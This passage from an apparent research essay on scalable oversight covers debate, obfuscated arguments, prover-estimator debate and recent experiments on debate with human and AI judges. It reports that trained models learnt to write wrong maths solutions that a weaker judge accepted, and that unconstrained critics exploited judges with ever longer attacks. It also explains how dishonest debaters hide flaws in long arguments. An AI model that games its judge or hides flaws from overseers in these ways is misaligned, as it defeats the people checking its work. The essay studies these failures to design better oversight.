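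These gaps matter more because the search selects the z with the highest score. If people, or the models that imitate them, overrate certain combinations of claims, the search will tend to find them. Shah argued that a more capable system will eventually find arguments that exploit any assumption that isn't quite true. Irving thought this did not have to happen. A well-designed numerical calculation keeps its rounding errors within known limits, and even a very intelligent adversary can't find an input that exceeds those limits. But this only helps if someone can work out how wrong the assumption may be and leave a large enough safety margin. Nobody has yet done this for judgements about z, and Irving was unsure whether the scheme would work at all.

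### Comparing small changes

People might avoid scoring z as a whole by judging only whether a change makes it more or less plausible. If z′ differs from z only because sentence s′ has replaced sentence s, then

P(z′) / P(z) = P(s′ | the rest of z) / P(s | the rest of z).

The probability of everything else cancels out, so nobody needs to know it. People usually revise their beliefs this way too, and it suits a search that proceeds by small steps.

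It makes the judgement smaller, but the two probabilities still depend on the rest of z. A new melting point on one page might contradict a calculation a million pages away, and a helper would have to find the conflict and show it to the overseer. A change to the latent code is also harder to judge than a change to one sentence, because it may alter the whole tree.

Small errors can also build up. Suppose each comparison overrates the new version by 0.01 on the logarithmic scale of the prior. After 10,000 steps, the total error is 100, far more than the 15 by which the sensible description of a husky beat the white-pixel rule. These errors would not cancel as random errors mostly do, because the search keeps the changes that people overrate and discards the ones they underrate.

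### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* describes experiments that revealed a more general problem with both debate and amplification. In these experiments, people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano stopped several of the debaters' tricks by changing the rules. For instance, a debater could use a word ambiguously and later claim whichever meaning was convenient, so they let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made. (With people, they could only approximate this.) But they found no fix for the more general problem, which they call obfuscated arguments.

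In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which. A simple example uses the product of two huge primes. A quick test proves that this number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, splits the candidates up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without making progress towards factoring the number, which is impractical.

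If the dishonest debater divides each range into ten, nine times over, there are a billion small ranges and only one contains a factor. A judge who follows a random path down this tree will almost certainly end at a true claim and miss the flaw. This happens because the judge follows only nine steps, which is also what made a huge z readable.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool anyone in practice, because a judge could see that testing whether a number has factors is much easier than finding them. Their physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build an argument of this kind, a debater chooses a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. If the answer is wrong, they soon have several false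 claims to build on, none of which looks suspicious.

Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. Two that Barnes and Christiano mapped had about 30 steps each when less than half complete. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable. The dishonest debater can always reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the judge cannot easily tell this from an honest debater's identical complaint about a bad argument.

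Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or would survive a few of them. Writing out the whole argument would avoid having to choose a path through it, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. This is partly why Barnes and Christiano turned to imitative generalisation, which is meant for knowledge that rests on many past cases instead of on an argument. This is somewhat circular, because a very large z would itself need debate or something like it.

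### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, only gives probabilities for how the subclaims might turn out together, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the last step, a person judges a simple claim. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it correctly said whether the probability was too high or too low.

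Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 90 per cent, but gives zero probability to all ten being true. If the prover picks one at random and claims that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points one time in ten. On average it gains nothing, so obfuscation doesn't help it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can use such probabilities to stop any dishonest prover from gaining an advantage, with computation comparable to the prover's.

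For the method to work, honest provers need a further assumption, called stability, that the conclusion does not depend on every subclaim being exactly right. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument.

For example, suppose that 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. At least 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If exactly 100 are wrong, chosen at random, each of the 400 has a one in four chance of being wrong but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 4. In a chain of ten steps that must all be right, a single error at a random step always breaks the chain even though each step is 90 per cent reliable, so ρ is 10.

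If an honest prover can find only unstable arguments, it loses even though it is right. The method is then safe but unhelpful. The prover must also know the answer to every subclaim it uses. An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and a version dated July 2026 corrects the error.

The theorem's guarantees are also weak for a deep tree. The honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks by a factor of ρ at each level, so with ρ = 4 and nine levels it is about a millionth of the largest reward in the last round. The limit on the estimator's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step, and that factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. These are worst-case limits and results may be better in practice, but training on such small rewards would be difficult.

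In imitative generalisation, prover-estimator debate looks more useful for applying z than for judging its prior. A forecast about lithium may rest on many separate passages and survive errors in some of them. The claim that all of z is true is about as unstable as a claim can be, since one false sentence would make it false.

### What happens in real debates

Experiments have tested debate on material much smaller than a library. In those closest to reading a huge z, the debaters can see a story that the judge can't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, notes that debate has beaten consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, in this setting. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from finding evidence. That is encouraging for z, because the overseer needs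 help finding the right page. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors by people judging a single consultant arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent can point out.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from non-experts about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

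| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, asked a related question after a debate | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Groups of people with weighted votes, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, though that increase could easily be due to chance. The results for AI judges were mixed across many settings, which matters because models would have to make most of the judgements in a search for z.

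Elasky and colleagues tested when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Further rounds of argument after a single critique brought no measurable improvement. The judge could see everything it needed for these problems, so the results may not apply to a deep tree, but they give no sign yet that models can lead a judge through many levels.

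Training makes the judge's task harder, because the models learn what persuades it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on difficult maths problems with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learnt to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, and accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent before falling. With a critic trained to attack each solution, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the first method and this one. The judge also stayed reliable, which matters more than the gain in accuracy because in real use nobody would have the answers needed to decide when to stop training.

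This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this exploitation but kept the critic from explaining complicated points. A dispute about how distant parts of z fit together may need much more than 150 words.

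### Whether helpers can do without interpretability

Helpers can shorten the reading, but the overseer must still be able to understand the pieces that are left to read, and splitting z up is not enough to ensure this. In an example that Christiano gave Filan, someone with a perfect simulation of atoms could say where the atoms were but not where the people were. Splitting that simulation into a billion parts would still give only facts about atoms.

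If z is a labelled network instead, the leaves of the tree are its parts and their labels. Two models could argue about what the part labelled "husky" implies for a photograph, and a judge could follow every step, even though the part actually detects snow. A critic might expose the false label, but only if it knew what the part detects or could run experiments to find out. Finding out would be interpretability research, carried out by the helpers. Writing the summaries at the upper levels would also require this research, since a true summary of a thousand interacting parts is an explanation of how they work.

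Interpretability could help debate in return. Obfuscated arguments succeed because the judge cannot tell whether a debater would have noticed a flaw. A tool that showed which claims a model represents as false, or whether it can judge a subclaim at all, would give the judge better evidence than the model's word. Christiano also told Filan that there were few credible approaches other than interpretability for catching a system that deliberately arranges what people see.

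Even very good tools might not remove the problem of judging z as a whole. In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving points out that some of what a model knows is statistical, and doubts that anyone could communicate it to people without a simplifying assumption. Irving thinks developers could still stay safe if the assumption is close enough to the truth that the remaining errors fit within a safety margin, or if they find a way to make the model act only on knowledge that people can interpret.
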